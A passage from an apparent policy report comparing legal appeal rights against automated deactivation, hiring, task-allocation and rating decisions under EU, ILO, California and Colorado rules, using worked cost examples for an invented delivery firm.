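Experienced reviewers are not always attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality. Those with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved, mainly because the more experienced recruiters did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that with higher-quality AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones. A firm that improves its fraud software therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will stay as alert as before. It should not install worse software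 to keep them alert, however, since that would produce more wrong flags.

The case for accountability and lighter caseloads rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides as practices that still need evaluation. They could backfire unless confirming a flag takes the same paperwork as rejecting it. The résumé experiment gave everyone four minutes, so it cannot show how they would have done with eight. No other experiment described here shows how many more errors the invented firm's reviewers would catch in forty minutes than in three.

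An employer can measure this itself. It does not know which of its current flags are wrong, but it can add old cases with known correct answers to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers release 15 of 30 wrong flags and 3 of 30 right ones, their rates are 50% and 10%, as in the example. Thirty cases of each kind give only a rough estimate, since the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The employer would have to repeat the test over several months to tell whether a longer review or hiding the score made a difference.

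## Setting out the appeal procedure

An employer can test its reviewers on old cases with known answers to learn how many wrong flags they miss, but a courier still needs a way to appeal when a reviewer misses a wrong flag against them.

Two texts cover nearly every step of an appeal procedure. Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through platforms a right to an explanation, a review and a correction. The 9 July 2025 version of California's SB 7 contained a more detailed appeal right, but the Legislature deleted it before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom then vetoed.

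### Notice and reasons

A firm can send reasons with every decision or only when a worker asks. Waiting for requests saves paperwork, but workers who don't know about the right won't use it. Article 11(1) combines the two approaches. A worker can request an explanation, which may be oral or written and must come "without undue delay". The platform must also send written reasons, without being asked, when it closes an account, refuses payment or makes any other decision that affects the essentials of its relationship with the worker. These reasons must arrive no later than the day the decision takes effect.

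Without advance notice, a courier may not learn the reasons for a deactivation until the morning the app locks. Seattle's ordinance requires advance notice of most deactivations, which gives workers a chance to respond while they are still earning. Advance notice is better suited to deactivations for poor ratings than for fraud, because a worker who is stealing parcels could continue during the notice period.

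In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitles such a person to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A mathematical formula is not enough, because the customer could not understand it. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

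By that measure, "we detected irregular activity on your account" explains nothing. The invented firm could instead show the tower-block courier what to disprove by saying that the fraud score was 93 because the phone recorded no arrival on seven deliveries to one address. It could add that, had those arrivals been recorded, the score would have been 41 and the account would have stayed open.

The 2025 ruling concerns the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, so a firm with a genuine human reviewer may argue that the ruling does not apply. Article 11(1) applies even when a human reviews the decision. It requires explanations to be "transparent and intelligible", and courts could well use the ruling to decide what that means.

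### The records and a person to ask

A courier who knows the reason for a decision still needs the location record to show that the reason is wrong. Under the GDPR, the courier can request their personal data, and the platform has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. The directive adds a right to take ratings and reviews elsewhere, with free tools for doing so. Neither law requires the platform to attach the records to its decision.

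The appeal form in SB 7's July text had a box that workers could tick to request the data that went into the software, its output, and any evidence that a reviewer had used. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), anyone who requested this material got 15 extra days to appeal. But the bill set no deadline for the employer to provide it, so the extra days could run out before the worker received it.

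Sending the records with the decision avoids the problem. This takes little extra work when the decision ends someone's work, because a reviewer should already have opened the same file. Firms can black out names if they object to sharing customers' details. They may also object that the file reveals how fraud detection works, but a courier's own location trace does not reveal the detection rules.

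The directive also gives workers a contact person with whom to discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons" behind a decision. That person must have the competence, training and authority needed for the role. Because the role is to explain decisions, the contact person need not have the authority to reopen an account. A good contact person can still save weeks by telling the courier that the missing arrivals matter and the refund claims do not. A law should state that these conversations do not pause any deadline, because a firm could otherwise use them to delay.

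### Time to appeal, and help with it

SB 7 gave workers 30 days to appeal after receiving the notice. Article 11 sets no deadline, though national law may add one. Employers can reasonably want a deadline, because customers forget what happened and firms delete location logs. But a courier may be ill, may read the language poorly, or may never see a notice that the firm sent only through the app it has just locked. Workers who have lost their income rarely delay on purpose, so a longer period does employers little harm. The period should start only when the worker has both the reasons and the records.

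Under Article 11(2) of the directive, workers' representatives can request a review on a worker's behalf where national law or practice allows it. Article 15 lets representatives of the self-employed act only where the protection of personal data is at stake. That would cover a faulty location record but perhaps not a dispute about whether the contract allowed the platform to close the account. Under SB 7's simpler rule, the worker could appoint any person or organisation except the employer, and the representative could see the data too.

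Besides writing letters, representatives can spot faults that individual workers can't see alone. For example, a union can notice a shared problem when it receives appeals from four couriers who delivered to the same tower block. The risk of allowing representatives is that claims companies will send hundreds of identical appeals for a fee. Requiring the worker's signature and a few sentences about the particular case would discourage this.

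### Whether the decision waits for the appeal

The law can let a deactivation stand until the firm answers, reopen the account as soon as the worker appeals, or delay the deactivation until the appeal is over. Article 11 does not suspend the decision during an appeal, so a closed account stays closed unless national law provides otherwise. SB 7 also left decisions in force, although California's Labor Commissioner could have ordered temporary relief while investigating a violation. This matters more when the firm has longer to answer.

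### Who reviews, and what they must ask

The person who made the decision knows the case best but also has the most reason to defend the decision. SB 7 therefore barred anyone involved in the decision from hearing the appeal. It also required the reviewer to have the authority to overturn the decision and the resources to evaluate it. An outside reviewer would be even more independent, but would need time to learn how the software works and would cost more per case.

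Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its second paragraph requires only that the platform review the decision and reply. It does not state that the reviewer must be someone other than the person who made the decision, or expressly that the reviewer must be human. A court would probably infer that the reviewer must be human from the heading and from the rule that only a human may close an account. It is less certain that a court would require a different person, so national lawmakers should add that requirement.

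Laws say even less about what the reviewer has to find out. SB 7 asked for an objective evaluation of "all evidence". For the tower-block appeal, a more useful instruction would list questions:

1. Did the event happen? The delivery photographs and other couriers' records at that address can answer this.
2. Does the rule fit the case? Treating a missing arrival as a missing delivery may work in a street of houses but not in a building that blocks the signal.
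3. Is the penalty in proportion? Someone who made one honest mistake may deserve a warning instead of deactivation.
4. Could the same fault have affected anyone else?

The first two questions restrict the reviewer to things that somebody can check. The third leaves more room for favouritism, which a published scale of penalties would limit.

### Answer, correction and compensation

The platform must give a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated reply" in writing within two weeks of receiving the request. A standard letter with the message that the team has reviewed the case and upheld the decision would not meet this requirement.

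Article 11(3) then gives the platform two weeks to correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, starting when the platform adopts the decision, not when the worker objects. If a courier asks for a review ten days after losing the account, the platform has until day 24 to reply, although the deadline for correcting the decision passed on day 14. Read literally, the paragraph obliges platforms to find their own mistakes without waiting for a complaint. That would be a demanding but useful duty, though platforms will dispute this reading. National laws could settle the point by keeping the two-week limit for errors that the platform should have noticed itself and requiring it to correct any other error within a day or two of a review finding it.

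The words "infringes the rights" cause a bigger problem. Suppose the platform's terms let it close accounts whenever it suspects fraud. The platform could concede that the courier delivered every parcel and still argue that closing the account infringed no right. The courier could reply that the GDPR requires accurate data, or that contract law requires good faith, but would have to win a legal argument even after winning the factual one. SB 7 avoided this by requiring correction whenever the reviewer determined that the decision should be overturned.

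Under SB 7, correction meant returning dismissed workers to their old job at the same pay and schedule, and erasing disciplinary measures from workers' files. The bill did not mention pay for the weeks between dismissal and reinstatement. It gave deactivated contractors the right to appeal but did not specify how to correct a deactivation.

The directive requires "adequate compensation" where correction is not possible. The better reading is that this covers the three weeks of lost work even after the platform reopens the account, because reopening it cannot give that work back. A platform might argue that reopening the account is a correction and that it owes nothing more, but Article 18 supports the broader reading, since it separately requires countries to provide compensation when platforms infringe rights under the directive.

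In every case of infringement, the platform must also take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the software or no longer using it. The invented firm would therefore have to fix its location rule. But Article 11 does not expressly require the firm to look for couriers who had already lost their accounts under the same rule, so it only partly meets the test of correcting an error for everyone it affected.

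### Who falls outside Article 11

Paragraph 5 excludes "business users" as the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation defines them. These are companies, or individuals acting professionally, who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed plumber who finds customers on a platform and contracts with each of them is a likely example. A courier is probably not one if the platform sells the delivery itself and pays the courier to make it. But a platform could try to rewrite its terms so that each courier contracts directly with the customer.

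Those excluded have some protection under the 2019 regulation. It requires platforms to give reasons for suspensions and, unless they are small, to run an internal complaints system. Platforms may answer complaints within "a reasonable time frame" instead of two weeks. The regulation is more generous on termination, since a platform must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to a business altogether.

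Paragraph 4 does not affect national dismissal and disciplinary procedures, so couriers with employment contracts keep their ordinary rights and must still meet the ordinary deadlines. In Germany, an employee has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to sue. An employee who asks the platform for a review on day 4 and gets the answer on day 18 has three days left to find a lawyer and sue.

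### Convention No. 193

The International Labour Conference, the annual assembly of the ILO's member states, adopted the convention on 12 June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention covers platform workers whether or not they are employees.

Article 13 requires states to make platforms tell workers and their organisations about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions. Workers must get this information before they start, and it must include how far the systems affect their working conditions and access to work. Article 14 requires states to ensure "responsible use" of these systems, consistent with the ILO's fundamental rights, which include collective bargaining, freedom from discrimination and a safe workplace.

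Article 15 sets out the appeal procedure. Workers can request a written explanation of a decision generated by an automated system if it is significant and harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review if the platform withholds money, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends the engagement. Both the explanation and the review must come "without unreasonable delay", and the state must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement".

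The article sets no time limit in days and imposes no duty to rectify or compensate. It requires a review only "as appropriate" and lets states take into account whether the worker is an employee, which gives governments wide discretion. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that it still requires a person who can consider the worker's account, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. On this reading, rerunning the same data through software does not count as a review.

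That is a sensible interpretation, because running the same rule again on the same location record would only repeat the error. But it comes from a scholar who, as the article discloses, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. The employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed Article 15 in private, so courts will find little in the official record to confirm or refute this interpretation. Platforms may also cite Article 24, which protects commercially sensitive information. De Stefano replies that this cannot become a blanket reason to refuse explanations.

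The convention passed by 406 votes to 8, but it binds only states that ratify it, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. In September, unions in Mauritius were lobbying their labour minister to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a notice from BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. Bot Populi reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the convention and those of Britain, India, Japan, Canada and Australia abstained, so couriers in those countries probably cannot rely on it soon.

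Article 15 may have more influence as a model. Wolters Kluwer's commentary argues that warehouse and office workers need the same explanation and review when software shapes a decision about their livelihood, because they know just as little about how it works. It adds that existing appeal procedures in some workplaces may justify different rules. The argument for extending the right is sound, but a country that copied Article 15 word for word would still have to set every deadline itself.

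### California's deleted appeal and its privacy rules

California came close to setting out an appeal procedure in law. Legislators amended SB 7 twice more, on 2 and 5 September 2025, and the bill that both houses passed a week later no longer contained the chapter on appeals. The Legislature kept a notice, a contact person and a copy of the worker's data from the past 12 months, which each worker could request once a year. An employee who requested the data after a warning in March could not have done so again when dismissed in November. Newsom's veto does not show what he thought of a full appeal right, because the bill he vetoed did not include one. The Senate let the veto stand in March 2026, and the successor law, SB 947, does not restore the appeal.

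A different Californian law offers one by an indirect route. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. A human counts as involved only if they

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
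- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

This test is better than "solely", because a manager who approves 300 deactivations in ten minutes has not analysed them. But a firm that meets the test is exempt from all these duties, even when its reviewer gets the case wrong.

A firm that doesn't meet the test must generally let people opt out of significant decisions the technology makes about them. According to the National Law Review, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Any employer can use this exception by setting up an appeal, although the law firm Kegler Brown describes the exceptions as narrow.

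Most large employers will probably prefer to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. An opt-out would force the hypothetical firm to run a second, manual system for every courier who asked, whereas an appeal creates work only in disputed cases. Couriers may not lose much by the exchange. An opt-out prevents harm only for those who foresee it, and few people will study a privacy notice in their first week in case the software later makes a mistake, but anyone can appeal after the harm has occurred. Letting firms replace the opt-out with an appeal gives them a reason to build appeals without being ordered to, and other lawmakers could copy this approach.

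The main weakness is how long an appeal can take. Businesses have 45 calendar days to answer and can extend this to 90, which may be tolerable for a customer correcting a marketing profile but not for a courier without an income.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the law firm Littler notes that the duties on automated decisions apply to employers only from 1 January 2027, and generally only to medium-sized and large for-profit ones. The regulations protect California residents, including independent contractors, so they cover couriers whom SB 947 leaves out.

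### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included a right to correct data and appeal. *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) recounts that the governor had doubts about the act from the start and that legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a bill to repeal and replace it. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect.

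The new law, SB 26-189, covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A person with an adverse outcome can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a "meaningful human review and reconsideration". ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the review is due only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act required human review where technically feasible. A phone call to the courier is always feasible, but a firm could argue that 300 such calls a month are not commercially reasonable.

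CFO Dive reports that the law also exempts software that only summarises or organises information for a person, provided it produces no score, recommendation or similar output that materially influences the decision. A one-line summary such as "seven deliveries without arrival, two refunds" contains no score, but it could lead a manager to the same wrong conclusion.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Colorado's attorney general must issue rules by then. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement. According to LawFuel, as of June 2026 a court order had suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI was to file that request only after the state had finished its rules. Workers in Colorado may therefore have the legal right for some time before the state can enforce it.

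### The deadlines compared

The 30-day limit for Colorado comes from Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

| Law or bill | Reasons or explanation | Answer to an appeal | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | serious decisions: by the day they take effect | two weeks from the request | two weeks from the decision |
| Convention No. 193, Article 15 | on request, without unreasonable delay | without unreasonable delay | no date |
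| GDPR | one month from the request, extendable to three | the same | the same, for inaccurate data |
| SB 7, July 2025 text (deleted) | notice with the decision, evidence on request | 14 business days from the appeal | 21 business days |
| California privacy rules | 45 days from the request, extendable to 90 | the same | the same, for inaccurate data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 30 days from the decision | "to the extent commercially reasonable" | on request, for inaccurate data |

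### Three weeks without an account

Suppose the tower-block courier works Monday to Friday, earns €100 a day and has no other job. The invented firm follows Article 11(2) but takes all the time the article allows.

| Day | What happens | Income lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | An employee confirms the flag, the account closes and written reasons arrive | €100 |
| Wednesday, day 2 | The contact person explains that missing arrivals at one address raised the score | €300 |
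| Friday, day 4 | The courier requests a review and attaches delivery photographs | €500 |
| Monday, day 14 | Two weeks have passed since the decision, so the Article 11(3) deadline expires | €1,100 |
| Friday, day 18 | The firm admits the error on the last day for a reply and reopens the account that evening | €1,500 |

This courier was quick and had photographs. Other rules would have produced very different losses for the same person:

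| Rule | Working days lost | Income lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation waits until the firm has answered the appeal | 0 | €0 |
| Account reopens on the next working day after the appeal | 5 | €500 |
| Account stays closed, firm answers within three working days | 8 | €800 |
| Account stays closed, firm answers after two weeks | 15 | €1,500 |
| Courier first waits a month for data under the GDPR, then appeals | 35 | €3,500 |
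| California privacy rules, answer after 45 days | 36 | €3,600 |
| SB 7's July text, both periods used in full | 40 | €4,000 |

SB 7 comes last because its 21 business days for correction appear to start only after the reviewer's decision. Reopening an account takes seconds, so a month seems hard to justify. SB 7 may have set this period with dismissed employees in mind, whose jobs someone else had since filled.

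Suspending the decision saves an innocent courier the whole €1,500. The difficulty is that the firm cannot tell who is innocent until it has looked, and all 300 flagged couriers would have a reason to appeal. If they all did, and all kept working for those 15 days, the 30 wrongly flagged would keep

30 × 15 × €100 = €45,000

while the 270 rightly flagged would work another

270 × 15 = 4,050 days

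Dividing the first figure by the second gives about €11, so suspending a decision during an appeal is worthwhile if a rightly flagged courier does less than €11 of harm per working day. A courier flagged for lateness probably does less than that, but one who steals a €20 meal every shift does more. If only a third of the rightly flagged couriers appealed, the threshold would rise to about €33. The calculation also counts a euro lost by a courier with rent to pay the same as a euro lost by the firm, which understates the case for suspension.

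Whether a deactivation takes effect before the firm answers the appeal should therefore depend on the grounds for it. For poor ratings, lateness or low acceptance rates, the account can stay open until the firm has answered. For suspected theft or violence, the firm can close the account at once, but should pay the worker's lost income if the appeal succeeds. With 30 successful appeals a month, that would cost the invented firm €45,000 if it took the full two weeks to answer and €24,000 if it answered in three working days. This would give the firm a reason to answer quickly, which Article 11 does not clearly do because its rule on compensation is uncertain.

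A clause that combines these choices could read:

When the employer informs the worker of a decision, it must send the reasons for the decision and the records behind it. The worker may appeal within 30 days of receiving both, alone or through a representative. A person who took no part in the decision must answer the appeal in writing within seven days. Until then the decision has no effect, unless the employer shows a specific danger in waiting. If the decision was wrong, the employer must reverse it within one working day, pay the worker's lost income, and find and correct other cases with the same fault.

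Employers will be tempted to see danger in every case, because the exception lets them close accounts at once. The duty to pay only partly limits that temptation, because it covers only workers who appeal and win. If a courier gives up and joins another platform, the employer owes nothing, even if its evidence was weak.

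## Adapting the duties to hiring, task allocation and performance evaluation

The appeal procedure for a closed account is designed for one worker, one disputed event and an account that the firm can reopen in seconds, but most decisions that software makes about workers don't fit these conditions. A rejected applicant may not know that software played a part, a delivery is finished before anyone could review who was assigned it, and a low rating may not affect a courier for months.

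These decisions also routinely affect many workers who never face dismissal. Software monitors the performance of 19% of EU workers, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%, according to figures from Eurofound, the EU's research agency for living and working conditions, cited in Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026).

The table compares deactivation with the other three areas. The hiring column describes a hypothetical large employer, and the other columns describe the invented delivery firm, whose couriers earn about €5 per order.

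| | Deactivation | Hiring | Task allocation | Performance evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 300 flags a month | 200,000 rejections a year | 200,000 offers a day | up to 200,000 rating updates a day |
| Stakes of one decision | the worker's income | one chance of a job | about €5 | nothing at first, later pay, shifts or the account |
| Evidence the worker has | records and memory of the event | the application, but nothing about the screening | their own offers, but not other couriers' | records and memory, while they last |
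| Can the firm undo it? | yes, within a day | not once someone else has the job | no, but it can change the rule | yes, until another decision relies on it |

### Hiring

Applicants now use AI to tailor their résumés to each job, as Giella reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). This probably increases the number of applications that employers' software screens.

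Several of the new laws do little for job applicants whom software rejects. California's SB 947 does not require review of hiring decisions. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell applicants, before selection starts, which automated systems they will use. But it gives the right to a review to "persons performing platform work", and a rejected applicant is not doing any work for the platform. The directive expressly extends its limits on data use to applicants, so a court may hesitate to read the same extension into the article on review.

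A European applicant can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if software alone made the decision. Article 22 may soon get more attention because, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment decisions for their coordinated enforcement in 2027.

The New York State Assembly's bill A9601, *An act to amend the labor law* (2026), would go further and require a person to review the software's output before any rejection. A rejected applicant could then ask for another human review. Employers would also have to tell applicants that they use an automated system, what data it analyses and what the human reviewer does. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Assembly's labour committee, according to the New York State Senate's website.

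The bill defines meaningful human review as "a deliberate evaluation" by someone with the authority to change the outcome. It sets no minimum time for the review and no deadline for answering a request. It also does not require employers to give reasons, so an applicant who asked for a review would have to guess what to dispute.

Suppose the large employer's software rejects 200,000 applicants a year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The employer needs

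200,000 × 0.05 × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours a year

or about one and a half full-time jobs. Giving every file the same attention before rejection would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time jobs. An employer that had to review everybody but budgeted only 2,500 hours would have 45 seconds for each file. New York's labour commissioner could issue rules under A9601 to prevent this, but the bill itself does not clearly do so.

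Colorado's SB 26-189 lets a rejected applicant request human review where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the software's output, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. The law firm Ogletree asks whether individual review would be commercially reasonable for fifteen applicants screened out by a résumé tool. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take less than four hours, which an employer could hardly call unreasonable. An employer with 10,000 requests has a stronger case for refusing, so the exception is most useful to employers whose software rejects the most people.

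Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that employers must complete a review within 45 days of the request, without help from AI. They have 30 days after a rejection to explain the software's role, so an applicant who requests a review as soon as the explanation arrives may not get an answer until 75 days after the rejection, when someone else will usually have the job.

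For applicants, a short deadline matters more than a long investigation. The employer could send reasons with the rejection, allow five days for review requests and answer them before it offers the job to anyone. This would slow hiring a little, and some employers would lose good candidates who had other offers. The delay would be easiest to justify for permanent jobs and hardest when a shop needs a cashier within days.

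Checking a random sample of rejections can find errors that nobody complains about. If an employer's software rejected 200,000 applications a year, reviewing 400 of them for 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. Finding 40 wrong rejections would suggest an error rate of about 10%, and probably between 7% and 13%, which is 14,000 to 26,000 people a year. The employer could then correct the rule, run the software again on all 200,000 applications and contact the people it should have considered.

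A rejection should count as wrong only if it rests on a checkable error, such as a misread date or a requirement that the job does not have. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who followed their own judgement instead of a hiring test made worse hires, so a reviewer's general liking for a candidate is a poor measure of error. A fault that caused 1% of rejections would appear about four times in a random sample of 400 files, so reviewers could miss it. Taking a separate sample for each ground of rejection would make it easier to notice.

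An applicant can benefit from a correction even after being turned down for the job. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, describes companies that search criminal record databases for employers. Their reports often contain errors, such as confusing the applicant with someone else, and receive little or no manual review. Without a correction, the same false record could appear again when the applicant next applies for a job. The employer should therefore correct the data, recalculate the score and invite the applicant to be considered for the next comparable job.

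The correction also has to reach whoever supplied the data, particularly if several employers use the same vendor. Under Colorado's October draft rules, an employer that did not hold the relevant data would have had 15 days to list every third party that did. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that employers cannot trace every vendor so quickly. The Chamber proposed naming only the company that supplied the data directly. An applicant misidentified in a background check would then learn which company ran the check, but not necessarily which database contained the original mistake.

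### Task allocation

If couriers disputed 1% of the invented firm's 200,000 daily offers and each review took 15 minutes, the firm would need 500 hours of review a day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. Each dispute would concern about €5, which may be less than the reviewer's time would cost.

The directive's right to a review already seems to cover such disputes, but the platform has two weeks to answer, and a food delivery is over well before then.

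A courier is more likely to need help with a pattern of offers than with a single one. Suppose a courier should average 20 offers a day but receives 17. A shortfall of three on one day is not evidence of a problem, because random variation often adds or removes four or five offers. Over 20 working days, the courier should receive 400 offers but receives 340. If offers arrive independently, the total typically varies by about √400 = 20, so a shortfall of 60 is three times the typical variation. Those 60 offers are worth about €300, or 15% of the courier's income.

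Chance alone would produce such a low total for about one courier in a thousand, or about ten people every four weeks among 10,000 couriers. The shortfall is therefore a good reason to make the firm look for a cause, but it does not prove that the rule is unfair. The courier may have worked in a quiet district, or the software may be counting long waits at one restaurant as slow riding.

The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their systems and how much each one counts. A courier can learn from this that past speed affects offers, but not that other couriers on the same streets got 20 offers a day. Only the firm has the data to make that comparison. Adams-Prassl proposes giving workers' representatives continuing access to individual workers' data in a machine-readable format, with each worker's consent, which would let a union make the comparison itself.

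A clause on patterns could read:

> One or more workers may challenge a rule, or a pattern of decisions over at least four weeks. Within two weeks, the employer must compare their work and pay with those of others who worked in the same area during the same hours, and explain any substantial difference. If the employer has no legitimate reason for the difference, it must change the rule and pay the workers what they lost.

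An appeal that takes weeks does not help a courier whom the app sends across an icy bridge tonight. The courier needs to be able to refuse the order immediately, without lowering their acceptance rate or getting fewer offers afterwards. A person can check the reason later. The firm should also stop offering the order until someone has looked at the route, because otherwise the software will send another courier across the same bridge.

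Article 12 of the directive requires platforms to assess the safety risks of their systems and take preventive measures, but it gives workers no express right to refuse a task. Separate EU safety law protects employees who leave a place of serious and imminent danger. Neither set of rules covers the genuinely self-employed. SB 947 bans employers from using software to violate safety law, according to GovBuddy's copy of the text, but someone has to enforce that ban after the violation.

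Some couriers would falsely claim danger to avoid badly paid orders. The firm can look for this in each courier's pattern of refusals, for example if one courier refuses a third of short trips while others accept them on the same streets. The firm should have to show dishonesty before imposing a penalty, since workers who fear punishment for a mistaken refusal may ride a route they believe is dangerous.

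Allocation software can leave workers some discretion without losing its value. Adams-Prassl describes a system that the British telecommunications company BT built for its repair engineers, with their input. It matched jobs to workers more accurately and saved money, and engineers could still influence their schedules and respond to unforeseen events. This is only one favourable case, and delivery firms have less time to reassign an order than BT has to reschedule a repair.

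### The two-yearly evaluation

Workers will not notice all harmful patterns, so Article 10 of the directive also requires platforms to look for them. Under paragraph 1, a platform must oversee the effects of individual decisions and, with workers' representatives involved, evaluate those effects regularly, at least every two years. The evaluation covers working conditions and equal treatment.

If the platform finds either a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed someone's rights, paragraph 3 requires it to take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean modifying the system or no longer using it. Paragraph 4 requires the platform to send information on the evaluation to platform workers' representatives, and to give it to workers and authorities on request.

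An evaluation can reveal problems that no individual appeal would expose. For example, an evaluation of all orders can show that women receive fewer evening orders than men, which a single courier could not see. Evaluation also partly fills a gap in the directive's appeal procedure, which does not expressly require a platform to look for others affected by the same error. Article 10(3) itself concerns only the future, but if an evaluation finds decisions that infringed workers' rights, the separate duty to rectify those decisions should apply even if nobody complained.

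Paragraph 3 requires a firm to act only under demanding conditions. Suppose the invented firm's software makes fewer offers to couriers who live far from the centre, but this creates no high risk of discrimination and breaches no contract. Even if the evaluation described the effect in detail, paragraph 3 would not oblige the firm to change anything.

Two years is also a long time between evaluations of software. The invented firm makes 146 million offers in that period, and a rule it introduced the week after one evaluation could run until the next. The continuing duty to oversee decisions should catch serious faults earlier, but it has no timetable. Adams-Prassl recommends a yearly assessment, with a redacted version for the public and the full version for regulators and workers' representatives. A better rule would require both a yearly assessment and a check soon after each major change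 to the software.

Self-employed couriers have less influence over the evaluation. Their representatives have no express right to take part in it and can obtain the results only in relation to the protection of personal data, the same limit that applies to their role in appeals.

### Performance evaluation

A rating can harm a worker long after people have forgotten how it was produced. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts how a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the American labour relations board in 2018 about a worker fired from a Baltimore warehouse. The letter, which The Verge published in 2019, described a system that tracked each worker's productivity rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity, without input from supervisors.

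Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed employees and said supervisors could override the process. The letter does not show that this worker's rate was wrong. But the system it describes depends heavily on accurate rates, and a supervisor who looks only at the final warning may have no reason to doubt the rate behind it.

Suppose a warehouse worker normally picks 100 items an hour and the minimum is 90. A broken scanner stops work for one hour of an eight-hour shift, so the worker picks 700 items and the software records an hourly rate of 87.5. That afternoon, the supervisor remembers the broken scanner and can correct the rate in a minute. Three months later, when a third warning leads to a dismissal hearing, the reviewer has only the three warnings and the worker's account of the broken scanner.

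A right to correct the score when the software produces it would prevent this, but the directive does not clearly provide one. It distinguishes systems that monitor or evaluate work from systems that take or support decisions, and the right to a review covers only decisions made or supported by the second kind. A courier with a wrong rating could argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that a score with a determining role is itself a decision. Otherwise, the courier may have to wait until they lose shifts or pay because of the rating, unless they first get it corrected through a GDPR request to correct personal data.

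Colorado's correction right also comes late, because it applies after an adverse outcome, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). It covers incorrect personal data, but the October draft rules confirmed that it excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Read literally, this would let the warehouse worker get the missing hour added to the record but leave the rate at 87.5. The employer should instead have to recalculate the score after a correction and withdraw any warning that depended on it.

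The same draft would have let people see their final score or rank. Crenshaw objected that disclosure could help people reconstruct a company's model and commit fraud, and asked that employers reveal only the categories of data behind a score. That concern is reasonable for a fraud detector but weak for a picking rate, which workers must know to notice that an hour is missing.

Telling workers about every change would overwhelm them, since the invented firm's software can update a rating after each of its 200,000 daily deliveries. The firm could notify couriers only when an entry counts against them. If 1% of deliveries led to such an entry and couriers disputed a tenth of them, the firm would receive 200 disputes a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 17 hours a day, or roughly two full-time jobs. Five minutes may be enough while the delivery photograph is on file and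 the customer remembers what happened. Until someone has checked a disputed entry, it should not count towards a warning or affect the courier's pay or shifts.

Customer ratings are harder to correct, because nobody can prove that a delivery deserved four stars instead of two. A reviewer can still determine whether the customer rated the right courier, or whether the restaurant caused the delay. If customers consistently give lower ratings to one ethnic group, the bias will show only in aggregate data, as it did in the résumé experiment.

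An accurate score can also do harm. Finunions reports that Eurofound linked performance monitoring with poorer health and well-being, though this does not prove that monitoring is the cause. In a union survey of Amazon employees published in 2023, 51% said the company's monitoring had harmed their physical health and 57% their mental health, but people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Workers under this kind of pressure need to be able to challenge the target itself, and a right to correction does not let them do that. Article 12 of the directive gives platform workers with an employment relationship a basis for such a challenge, because it bars platforms from using these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on them.

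## Results of existing appeal schemes

Most rights to correct a rating or dispute a target are too new to have produced results. Appeals against deactivation have a longer record, mainly from ride-hailing drivers in Seattle since 2021 and platform workers in Australia since February 2025.

### Seattle's first scheme

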